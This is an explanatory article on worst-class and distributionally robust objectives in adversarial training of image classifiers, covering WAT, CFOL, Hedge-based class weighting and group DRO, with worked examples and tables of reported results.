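# Worst-class and distributionally robust objectives in adversarial training

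## What does it mean to train for the worst class instead of the average?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly to push the classifier towards a wrong label, and the classifier learns from the altered image. The usual procedure minimizes the average loss over all images, and the resulting classifier often withstands attacks well on some classes and badly on others. Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups proposed minimizing the loss on the worst class, or on the worst mixture of classes, instead.

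### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed so little that a person would hardly notice, but that the classifier gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) define this precisely in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an image that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image that lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, under a chosen distance measure, and receives a different label.

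Most work on class gaps measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, the customary limit is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. This limit is a convention that approximates "looks the same to a person", because nobody can write that down as a formula.

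Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in the form that almost everyone has used since. Write $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss, $x$ and $y$ for an image and its true label, and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

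The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is training the model to reduce that loss. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed attack can raise the loss much on that image, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts near the original image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back inside the limit, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. The trainer then updates $\theta$ using the gradient at the altered image. Danskin's theorem would justify that update if the loss were smooth and the attack exact, but neither condition holds for a real network. The support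 for the procedure is empirical, since the loss on attacked images falls steadily during training. This procedure is known as standard adversarial training. Papers also label it PGD-AT or ERM-AT, where ERM stands for "empirical risk minimization", the ordinary practice of minimizing average loss on the training data.

### What the average leaves out

The expectation in the formula is an average over all images. CIFAR-10's ten classes have the same number of images, so each class gets a tenth of the weight, however well or badly the model does on it.

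In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) used standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. Under attack, it classified 51% of the test images correctly, but only 23% of those in its worst class. The classes are equal in size, so scarce data cannot explain the gap. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, named this phenomenon "robust fairness". The term is still used, although the groups are usually image classes such as cats and lorries rather than groups of people. The problem has persisted through several generations of training methods. When Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed certified robustness scores for each class in 17 public CIFAR-10 models, cat was the weakest class in 76% of them.

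Pethick and colleagues give the example of a street-sign system with 99% average accuracy that never recognizes a stop sign. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also briefly makes a security argument that a skilled attacker can find out which classes are weak and target them. The average over classes overstates the protection against such an attacker.

### The worst-class objective

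To train for the worst class one first needs a separate loss for each. The class robust risk of class $k$ is the expected loss on images of that class when each of them is perturbed as harmfully as the limit allows:

$$R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\,\mid\, y=k}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,k)\Big]$$

Standard adversarial training minimizes the average of these numbers, with each class weighted by its share of the data. The worst-class objective is

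$$\min_\theta\;\max_{k}\;R_k(\theta)$$

Pethick and colleagues arrived at the worst-class objective with their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), and so did Li and Liu (2023) in *WAT* (short for "worst-class adversarial training"). The worst-class risk is always at least as large as the average risk, because an average never exceeds its largest term. Lowering the worst-class risk therefore lowers an upper bound on the average risk, although that bound may still be high.

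A classifier with four classes of equal size and robust losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has an average loss of 0.5 and a worst-class loss of 0.8. A second classifier, with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, has an average of 0.525 and a worst-class loss of 0.6. It is slightly worse than the first under the average objective used in standard adversarial training, but much better under the worst-class objective. A third classifier, with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, has a far lower average than either (0.275) but ties with the first under the worst-class objective, which depends only on the highest class loss.

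The worst-class loss also doesn't depend on how common each class is. If the fourth class made up only a tenth of the data and the other three shared the rest equally, the first classifier's average loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.44, but its worst-class loss would still be 0.8.

### From picking a class to weighting the classes

The maximum over classes is awkward to train with directly because it selects a single class, so each training step uses only images of that class. When two classes have nearly equal losses, small fluctuations in the estimated losses will switch the selection back and forth.

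The way round this is to let the classes share the attention. Give each class a weight $w_k$, with all weights non-negative and summing to one. The set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex, written $\Delta$. Then

$$\max_k R_k(\theta)\;=\;\max_{w\in\Delta}\;\sum_k w_k\,R_k(\theta)$$

The proof takes two lines. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the right side is no greater than the left. And putting all the weight on the worst class makes the weighted average equal to that class's loss, so the right side is no smaller. In the four-class example:

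| Weights on the four classes | Weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 |

Equal weights give back the average, and the top value comes with all the weight on the last class.

Choosing weights over the classes instead of a single class leaves the objective equally strict. For a fixed classifier with a single worst class, the maximizing weights still sit entirely on that class. The advantage is that the weights are continuous and the loss is linear in them, so an algorithm can adjust them gradually. Intermediate weights, such as those in the second row, can arise because the algorithm has not yet moved all the weight to one class, or because a constraint prevents it from doing so. They can also arise from ties. Suppose training brings the fourth class down from 0.8 to 0.6, level with the third.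 Any division of the weight between those two now attains the maximum, and a sensible division is one under which the next training step does not improve one of them at the other's expense.

Writing out the class robust risk in full gives the min-max-max form:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w\in\Delta}\;\sum_k w_k\;\mathbb{E}_{x\,\mid\, y=k}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,k)\Big]$$

The objective can be seen as a game with three players. The trainer chooses $\theta$ to minimize the weighted total loss. A second player, already present in standard adversarial training, chooses a perturbation $\delta$ for each image to maximize that image's loss. The third player is new and chooses $w$, one vector for the whole data set, to maximize the weighted total. Pethick and colleagues describe the two maximizing players as a single attacker who picks both the class and the perturbation.

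The most harmful perturbation of an image doesn't depend on the class weights, because a weight only scales the image's loss. An algorithm can therefore attack the images first, total the losses by class, and then set the weights. The trainer's updates can't be separated from the weights in this way, because each update changes the losses of all classes, usually by different amounts, and therefore changes the best weights.

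Li and Liu add the overall average to the list as a "class 0", so their maximum runs over $K+1$ items for $K$ classes. In the example, the list becomes 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, and the maximum is still 0.8. Adding the average never changes the maximum, because the average can't be the largest item unless all the classes are equal. The addition matters only while the algorithm runs, when it lets the algorithm put weight on the average directly.

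### Distributionally robust optimization

The same objective has a second reading, in terms of data distributions. Ordinary training takes the distribution of the data as given and minimizes the expected loss under it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from the admission that this distribution is itself uncertain. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the field, one specifies a family of plausible distributions and looks for the decision that performs best under the worst of them. The family is the uncertainty set. (Kuhn and colleagues say "ambiguity set". So do Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review*, who keep "uncertainty set" for ranges of unknown parameter values. Papers on adversarial training use both terms for sets of distributions.)

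Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, connect the worst-class objective to distributionally robust optimization (DRO). If the training data is a mixture of class distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_k w_k P_k$ with $w$ in the simplex, then the worst distribution in the set consists entirely of the worst class. DRO over this set is therefore the same as the worst-class objective. With known groups in place of classes, it is called group DRO. Only the class proportions vary within the set, so it includes a distribution made up entirely of cats but none with unfamiliar kinds of cat.

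A larger set of mixtures makes the objective more cautious. In the four-class example, the objective is 0.5 if the set contains only the equal mixture and 0.8 if it contains all mixtures. Sets of intermediate size give values in between, and Zhang and colleagues use such sets in fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), as do Zhi and colleagues in class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT). Although these methods are described in terms of uncertain distributions, the CIFAR-10 test set has the same class proportions as the training set. The worst mixture is used there to improve performance on the weakest classes.

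### The highest loss and the lowest accuracy

Everything so far concerns losses, but people report, and mostly care about, accuracy. The class with the highest loss is not necessarily the one with the lowest accuracy.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. In a hypothetical class A, every attacked image gets probability 0.45 for the true label and 0.55 for a rival. Every prediction is wrong, so robust accuracy is zero, but the loss is only about 0.80. In class B, half of the attacked images get probability 0.99 for the true label and half get 0.01, with the remainder going to a single rival. Robust accuracy is 50%, but the loss is about 2.31 because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors. An algorithm that weights classes by cross-entropy will therefore give more weight to B, even though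 A has the lower robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein point to a related weakness of cross-entropy. It changes when all of a classifier's raw output scores are multiplied by a positive constant, even though every decision stays the same. Zhang and colleagues judge that cross-entropy represents the differences between classes poorly, so they compute their class weights from a margin loss instead. This loss is the probability of the strongest wrong label minus that of the true one. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In the example it averages 0.10 for A and 0 for B, so it ranks the two correctly. But the margin loss still doesn't measure accuracy, and its average can also mislead in some cases.

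Only the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, matches accuracy exactly, so a theorem about the worst-class loss is a theorem about worst-class accuracy only if it uses that loss. Pethick and colleagues state their theory for the zero-one loss. But the network has to be trained on a smoother loss, because the zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it.

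### How to read robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. An image misclassified before any attack also counts as a failure. Average robust accuracy covers all test images, while worst-class robust accuracy is the figure for the class where it is lowest. In practice, the measured values of both are upper bounds, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists.

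Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used. "PGD-20" means PGD with 20 steps, a common test for models trained with 7 or 10 steps. Croce and Hein showed that PGD can overstate robustness considerably, partly because its step size is fixed and partly because the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when the classifier is very confident. Their AutoAttack runs two improved versions of PGD and two attacks of a different design, one of which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They tested more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack and in nearly every case measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported.

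The choice of attack matters more for the worst class than for the average. When Pethick and colleagues switched from PGD-20 to AutoAttack on their standard model, average robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.4%, and worst-class robust accuracy fell from 23.5% to 12.6%. Zhang and colleagues report results under both attacks for four larger CIFAR-10 models, all Wide-ResNet-34-10 networks with no method applied to reduce gaps between classes. One used standard adversarial training. The others used TRADES, which adds a robustness penalty to the loss on clean images; MART, another variant of adversarial training; and TRADES-AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training.

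| Training method | PGD-20: average (worst class) | AutoAttack: average (worst class) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% (29.9%) | 52.5% (24.4%) |
| TRADES | 55.3% (27.1%) | 52.5% (23.2%) |
| MART | 56.2% (32.5%) | 51.0% (22.0%) |
| TRADES-AWP | 59.2% (28.8%) | 56.2% (25.8%) |

MART has the highest worst-class accuracy of the four methods under PGD-20 but the lowest under AutoAttack. Comparing worst-class figures from two papers therefore means little unless both used the same attack. Where a paper reports both, the AutoAttack figure is more reliable.

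## How do no-regret methods choose the class weights during training?

The most direct way to help a weak class is to give it a larger, fixed weight in the training loss. Li and Liu tried this with TRADES on a ResNet-18. Their weakest CIFAR-10 class was class 4 (cat, in the data set's usual order), so they varied its weight from 0.05 to 0.25 and split the remainder equally among the other nine classes. Increasing the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 raised worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered average robust accuracy by 0.09%. Increasing it further to 0.25 lowered both.

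Li and Liu don't state whether 23.1% means percentage points or a relative increase. The gain also looks larger because it is measured from a low starting weight. Equal weighting gives each of the ten classes 0.1, so at 0.05 the weakest class counts half as much as it does in standard training, and part of the improvement comes from returning it to equal weight. The decline at the upper end is more informative. At 0.25, class 4 counts three times as much as any other class, and a likely explanation for the decline is that another class became the weakest, though Li and Liu don't discuss this.

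Pethick and colleagues based their fixed weights on a first run of standard adversarial training. They measured the robust accuracy of each class, then trained again, drawing more images from the classes with low accuracy. Worst-class robust accuracy was 23.5% after the first run and 21.8% or 23.3% after the second, depending on how far the sampling departed from uniform. The worst-class figure for standard training has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three random seeds, so neither result is detectably different from it.

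This experiment tested a weak version of the idea. Pethick and colleagues sampled classes with probabilities proportional to the exponential of minus the accuracy, which varies little for accuracies between 0 and 1. Based on the published accuracies, the weakest class could have received a probability of at most about 0.13. They then mixed these probabilities with uniform ones, which lowered this maximum to 0.116 in one run and 0.103 in the other. In Li and Liu's sweep, the setting that worked was 0.15. The experiment therefore shows that a small fixed correction does not help the worst class, but it did not test larger ones.

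The better argument against fixed weights is that they are hard to tune. Trying just three values for each of nine classes (the tenth follows, since the weights sum to one) would take 19,683 full training runs. Tuning the classes one at a time doesn't work either, because they affect each other. Pethick and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian and colleagues (2021) in which changing the weight of class 5 improved the accuracy of class 3. The right weights may also change during training.

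### Training as a game

WAT and CFOL both adjust the class weights during training by playing the game between the trainer (the model player) and the chooser of the class weights (the weight player) in rounds. In round $t$, the model player picks parameters $\theta^t$ and the weight player picks weights $w^t$. $L_k(\theta)$ is the loss of class $k$ measured on actual data, as opposed to the expected loss $R_k(\theta)$. The weight player gains the weighted loss $\sum_k w_k^t L_k(\theta^t)$ and the model player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

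The weight player can do badly by putting all the weight on whichever class was worst in the previous round. Suppose there are two classes, and training on one for a round brings its loss to 0 while the other's rises to 1. The losses then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weight player always puts all the weight on the class that has just improved, so the weighted loss it is trying to maximize is 0 in every round. Keeping all the weight on either class throughout would have given an average of 0.5 per round.

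Regret measures this shortfall. It is the difference between what the best single class would have paid over the whole run and what the weight player actually collected:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\max_k\sum_{t=1}^T L_k(\theta^t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_k w_k^t\,L_k(\theta^t)$$

In the alternating example, the regret after $T$ rounds is $T/2$, which is proportional to $T$. A strategy is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) distinguishes a loss game, where the player wants a low total, from a reward game, where the player wants a high one. The weight player is in a reward game because it wants a high class loss.

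The connection to the worst class comes from rearranging the definition and dividing by $T$:

$$\max_k\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_k(\theta^t)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_k w_k^t\,L_k(\theta^t)\;+\;\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}$$

If the model player keeps the weighted loss low and the weight player has little regret per round, then no class has a high loss when averaged over all the models produced during training. The last model can still have a high loss on some class.

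### Hedge

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, is a no-regret strategy for losses that stay within a fixed range. It keeps a running total of each class's loss and makes the weights proportional to the exponential of those totals:

$$w_k^{t+1}=\frac{\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}L_k(\theta^s)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}L_j(\theta^s)\big)}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how much the weights change. Equivalently, one can multiply each current weight by $\exp(\eta L_k)$ and then rescale the weights to sum to one.

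Take four classes with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The exponentials of the losses are about 1.22, 1.49, 1.82 and 2.23, and they add up to 6.76. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.33. If the losses stayed the same, further steps would continue as follows:

| Hedge steps taken | Weights on the four classes | Weighted loss |
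|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.28, 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.12, 0.86 | 0.77 |

The weighted loss rises towards the worst-class loss of 0.8. In real training, the class losses would change at the same time, because the weights also affect how the model is updated.

The ratio between two classes' weights depends only on the gap between their accumulated losses. In the alternating example, the two totals never differ by more than 1. With a small step size, Hedge therefore keeps both weights near one half and collects a loss of almost 0.5 per round, whereas following the worst class collected nothing. But because the totals include losses from earlier in training, a class that was weak for the first half keeps its extra weight after it has improved, until the other classes' totals catch up.

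Hedge also requires the loss of every class in every round. In adversarial training, that means attacking images from all classes just to set the weights, which takes far too much computation to do on the full training set at each step. WAT therefore updates the weights rarely and on a small set of images, while CFOL uses estimates of the class losses.

### WAT: one update per epoch, from held-out images

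Li and Liu train with the TRADES loss. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a network output $f(x)$, they define it as

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second measures how much the perturbation changes the network's output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A class can therefore have a high loss because the network misclassifies its clean images, because small perturbations change the output a lot, or both.

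On CIFAR-10 the procedure runs like this:

1. Set aside 300 of the 5,000 training images in each class as a validation set, which the network never trains on.
2. Assign equal weights of 1/11 to eleven options: the ten class losses and the average loss over all images.
3. Train for one epoch (one pass through the training images) on the weighted sum of the eleven losses.
4. Compute the same eleven losses on the validation images.
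5. Add these to the running totals and apply Hedge to get the weights for the next epoch.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 100 epochs, then choose one of the resulting models.

Li and Liu's main CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18 use a step size of 0.1. With this step size, if one class's validation loss exceeds another's by 0.5 in every epoch, its weight is 1.65 times the other's after ten epochs and 148 times the other's after a hundred.

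Including the average as an eleventh option leaves the maximum unchanged but alters how the weights change during training. With $K$ classes of equal size, the average spreads its weight $w_0$ equally among them, so class $k$ has a combined weight of $w_k+w_0/K$. The combined weights still sum to one, so the average adds no new mixtures. In the four-class example, one Hedge step over all five options gives combined class weights of 0.19, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.31, which are slightly more even than before. After ten steps with unchanged losses, the easiest class would have a combined weight of 0.012, compared with 0.002 under plain Hedge. This effect fades if one class stays worst, because the average accumulates loss more slowly than that class and Hedge gradually takes weight away from the average. Li and Liu include the average only so that the algorithm can choose it directly.

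### Which model does WAT keep?

Training produces a model after each epoch, and the last step of WAT selects one of them. Li and Liu print the selection rule as

$$f^*=\arg\max_{k\in[K]}\;\min_{f\in\{f^1,\dots,f^T\}}L_k^{\text{val}}(f)$$

Read literally, this rule returns a class number, not a model. The inner minimum is each class's lowest validation loss across the saved models, and the outer "arg max" returns the class for which that loss is highest. Li and Liu print the same rule in the AAAI conference proceedings version.

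The expression resembles the left side of the paper's convergence theorem, which concerns $\max_k\min_t L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)$. That quantity takes the minimum separately for each class, so the minima can come from different epochs. Suppose one saved model has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two classes, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. The lowest loss for each class is 0.1, so the quantity equals 0.1, but both models have a worst-class loss of 0.9.

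The natural rule would swap the two operations. It would first find each model's worst class, then keep the model with the lowest worst-class loss, $\arg\min_f\max_k L_k^{\text{val}}(f)$. Li and Liu may well have used this rule, but the printed formula leaves that unclear. The choice of rule matters because model selection alone can change worst-class accuracy by several points. Pethick and colleagues normally chose among the epochs of a run by average robust accuracy on held-out images. When they chose by worst-class accuracy instead, worst-class test accuracy for standard adversarial training rose from 23.5% to 28.6%.

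### CFOL: an update at every step, from sampled images

CFOL updates the weights at every training step, using only the images already drawn to train the network. For each image, the algorithm observes only the loss of that image's class. In online learning, this is called a bandit problem. The standard solution is Exp3, from Auer and colleagues (2002), which estimates the missing losses and passes the estimates to Hedge. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes it similarly.

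The convergence proof for CFOL follows the one for an earlier algorithm of the same design, focused online learning (FOL), from *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016). FOL keeps a weight for every training example, so it targets the single worst example, whereas CFOL keeps a weight for every class. CFOL therefore has far fewer weights to learn (10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 50,000 for FOL) and gets much more feedback about each one. Under uniform sampling, an epoch draws each image about once but each class about 5,000 times.

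One step of CFOL goes as follows, for a single image:

1. Draw a class $y$ from the current sampling probabilities $p$.
2. Draw an image uniformly from the training images of that class.
3. Attack the image and update the network on the result.
4. Divide the image's loss by $p_y$. This is the estimated loss of class $y$. The estimate for every other class is zero.
5. Multiply the estimates by $\eta$ and add them to the classes' running scores.
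6. Turn the scores into Hedge weights $q$ by taking exponentials and rescaling.
7. Mix these with uniform probabilities to get the next $p_k=\gamma/K+(1-\gamma)q_k$.

In practice, the algorithm uses batches of 128 images and draws each image's class independently from $p$. Pethick and colleagues use $\gamma=1/2$ and a step size of $2\times10^{-6}$ in most experiments. The extra computation is negligible because ordinary adversarial training already includes the attack and the network update.

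CFOL's code sketch trains the network on a smooth loss but updates the class scores with the zero-one loss. Its class weights therefore depend on the errors that robust accuracy counts, though measured on training images, whereas WAT's weights depend on the TRADES loss, which can rank the classes differently.

### Why divide by the sampling probability?

Without the division, CFOL would favour whichever classes it happened to sample most. A class that came up five times as often would accumulate loss about five times as fast, rise in weight, and come up more often still. Dividing by $p_k$ cancels this effect exactly. The algorithm draws class $k$ with probability $p_k$ and then records $L_{k,i}/p_k$ for a random image $i$ of that class; otherwise it records zero. The expected value of the estimate $\widetilde L_k$ is

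$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widetilde L_k\big]=(1-p_k)\cdot 0+p_k\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_i[L_{k,i}]}{p_k}=L_k$$

so the estimate is unbiased for every class that has some chance of selection.

In the four-class example, the true losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With uniform sampling, drawing the last class yields estimates of 0, 0, 0 and 3.2, while drawing the first yields 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. The estimates from a single draw can be far from the true losses, but their average over the four equally likely draws equals the true losses.

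Each estimate is so noisy that the step size has to be small. With a step size of 1, a single draw of the last class would raise its Hedge weight from 0.25 to 0.89. A single draw of the first class would raise its weight to 0.43, although it is the easiest of the four. The scores come to reflect the real differences between classes only over many small steps. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a regret bound that is larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$ when the learner sees only one payoff per round, which is about 3.2 for ten classes and 10 for a hundred.

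### Why mix with uniform sampling?

Dividing by a very small probability produces a very large estimate. For example, a misclassified image from a class with $p_k=0.001$ produces an estimate of 1,000. Such estimates are rare enough to leave the average correct, but their variance is high, and Hedge puts the accumulated estimates into an exponential. Neu explains that the usual remedy is to force some uniform exploration, which bounds the range and variance of the estimates. With $\gamma=1/2$ and ten classes, no class has a sampling probability below 0.05, and no estimate exceeds 20.

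Another textbook, *Online Learning* (2019), shows that Exp3 works without any uniform component when the player minimizes losses. In that version, a rare, very large estimate lowers the weight of an option that already had hardly any, so little changes. In the reward version, such an estimate raises the weight, possibly by a huge factor. CFOL could switch to the loss version by recording $1-L$ for each sampled image and subtracting it, since the class with the most errors also has the fewest correct answers. Neu proposes, also for the loss version, dividing by $p_k$ plus a small constant, which caps the estimates but biases them slightly.

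At the step size that Pethick and colleagues use, exploding estimates are probably less of a problem than this suggests. An error in a class with $p_k=0.001$ would add only 0.002 to its score. The mixing has a larger effect on which images the network trains on. Even if Hedge put all of $q$ on one of ten classes, CFOL would draw only 55% of its images from that class and 5% from each of the others. In the four-class example, the shares would be 62.5% and 12.5%, for a weighted loss of 0.65, halfway between the average of 0.5 and the worst-class loss of 0.8. With $\gamma=1/2$, CFOL therefore in effect trains on an equal mix of the average and worst-class objectives. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler use the same mix. They acknowledge that so much uniform sampling can increase regret in general, but in their setting it slows convergence only by a constant factor.

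### The sign in the printed update

Step 5 above adds the estimated loss to a class's score. Pethick and colleagues print this update with a minus sign, as $w_k\leftarrow w_k-\eta\widetilde L_k$, in both the main text and the appendix. Taken literally, their version favours the easy classes. On the four-class example, one full-information step would give weights of 0.33, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, which are the correct weights in reverse order. Further steps would push the Hedge weights towards the class with the lowest loss.

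The proof requires a plus sign in the Hedge update because its main lemma bounds the regret of a player who maximizes loss. This regret is the total loss that the best fixed choice of class would have collected, minus the total the algorithm collected. If the four losses stayed constant, the minus sign would move the Hedge weights toward the class with loss 0.2, while the best fixed choice would collect 0.8 per round. The regret would grow by about 0.6 per round and, for a small step size, soon exceed the bound.

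The sign error may come from Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, whose running text has the same mistake. Their pseudo-code correctly multiplies the weight of a sampled example by $\exp(+\eta\,\ell/p)$. Textbook versions of Exp3 use a minus sign in the exponent because they describe a player who minimizes losses, and it is easy to copy the formula without reversing the sign.

The sign error is almost certainly confined to the printed formula. Pethick and colleagues plot the sampling distribution that CFOL learned on CIFAR-10, and it sampled the hardest classes most. The minus sign would have produced the opposite. The code sketch for CFOL doesn't show which sign the sampler uses, because it passes the step size times the zero-one loss to the sampler but omits the sampler's inner workings.

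### How the two methods differ

| | WAT | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that sets the weights | TRADES loss | Zero-one loss under attack |
| Source of the images | 300 held-out images per class | The current training batch |
| Weight updates on CIFAR-10 | Once per epoch, 100 in all | Every training step, up to about 78,000 |
| Effect of the weights | Scale each class's loss | Set how often each class comes up |
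| Guaranteed share for each class | None that lasts | 5%, with ten classes and $\gamma=1/2$ |

Scaling a class's loss has the same average effect on the gradient as sampling the class more often. If $g_k$ is the average gradient for images of class $k$, then sampling classes with probabilities $p$ gives an expected gradient of $\sum_k p_k g_k$. Sampling all $K$ classes equally and multiplying each gradient by $Kp_k$ gives the same sum. Pethick and colleagues tested a version of CFOL that reweights the loss this way, and its update matches that of a well-known group DRO algorithm. It reached 31.0% worst-class and 49.6% average robust accuracy, compared with 32.0% and 50.1% for the sampling version. These differences are too small to distinguish the two versions, since CFOL's worst-class accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds.

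Sampling and reweighting still behave differently within a single epoch. If CFOL draws 55% of 50,000 images from one class, the network trains on each of that class's 5,000 images five or six times on average, with a fresh attack each time. Every other class gets only 2,500 draws. Reweighting uses each image once and multiplies its gradient by up to 5.5, so a few images can dominate an update. However, uniform sampling removes one reason for mixing, because the algorithm then divides every loss by $1/K$ and no estimate can exceed $K$.

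The choice between training and validation images may matter more. A network can memorize a weak class's training images and still fail on new ones. CFOL would then stop raising that class's weight because there would be few training errors, while WAT's validation loss for the class would stay high. However, WAT has to hold out 6% of the training data, run an extra round of attacks after each epoch, and wait until the epoch ends to update the weights. Neither Li and Liu nor Pethick and colleagues report an experiment that changes only which images are used, so it is unknown how much of either method's gain depends on this choice.

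## How do these objectives relate to group distributionally robust optimization?

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group in a data set, where the trainer defines the groups. The worst-class objective is the special case where each class is a group and the loss is the loss under attack. The main experiments on group DRO used networks trained without attacks. In those experiments, group weights had little effect once a network fit all of its training data, because almost no training loss remained to be weighted. CFOL and WAT both weight the training loss, so the same problem could affect them.

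### How group DRO works

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop networks from learning shortcuts, such as recognizing a bird by its background. For their Waterbirds data set, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Label and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network that relies on the background does well on average but badly on the two rare groups.

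They also divided two existing data sets into groups by label and by a feature the network might use as a shortcut. In CelebA, the network predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups combine this label with the presence of words like "never", which often signal a contradiction.

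With $m$ groups and $P_g$ as the data distribution of group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in\Delta}\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

As with classes, the worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group, so training minimizes the loss of the worst group. This form of the objective is still used, for example in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which groups patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered.

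Sagawa and colleagues train with an online algorithm. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by $q_g$.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm for group distributionally robust optimization updates the group weights with Hedge, using one observed loss at a time. It adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues (2019) instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

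### When the network fits everything

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training under three regimes. "Standard" means training to convergence with the usual weak penalty on large network weights, or with no penalty for MultiNLI. "Strong penalty" raises the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. "Early stopping" uses the standard settings but stops after one epoch on the image datasets, instead of 300 or 50, and after three epochs on MultiNLI, instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

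| Data set and regime | Ordinary training: training set (test set) | Group DRO: training set (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% (60.0%) | 100.0% (76.9%) |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% (41.1%) | 100.0% (41.1%) |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% (65.7%) | 99.0% (66.4%) |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% (21.3%) | 97.5% (84.6%) |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% (37.8%) | 93.4% (86.7%) |
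| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% (6.7%) | 74.2% (86.0%) |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% (25.0%) | 85.1% (88.3%) |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% (66.0%) | 83.3% (77.7%) |

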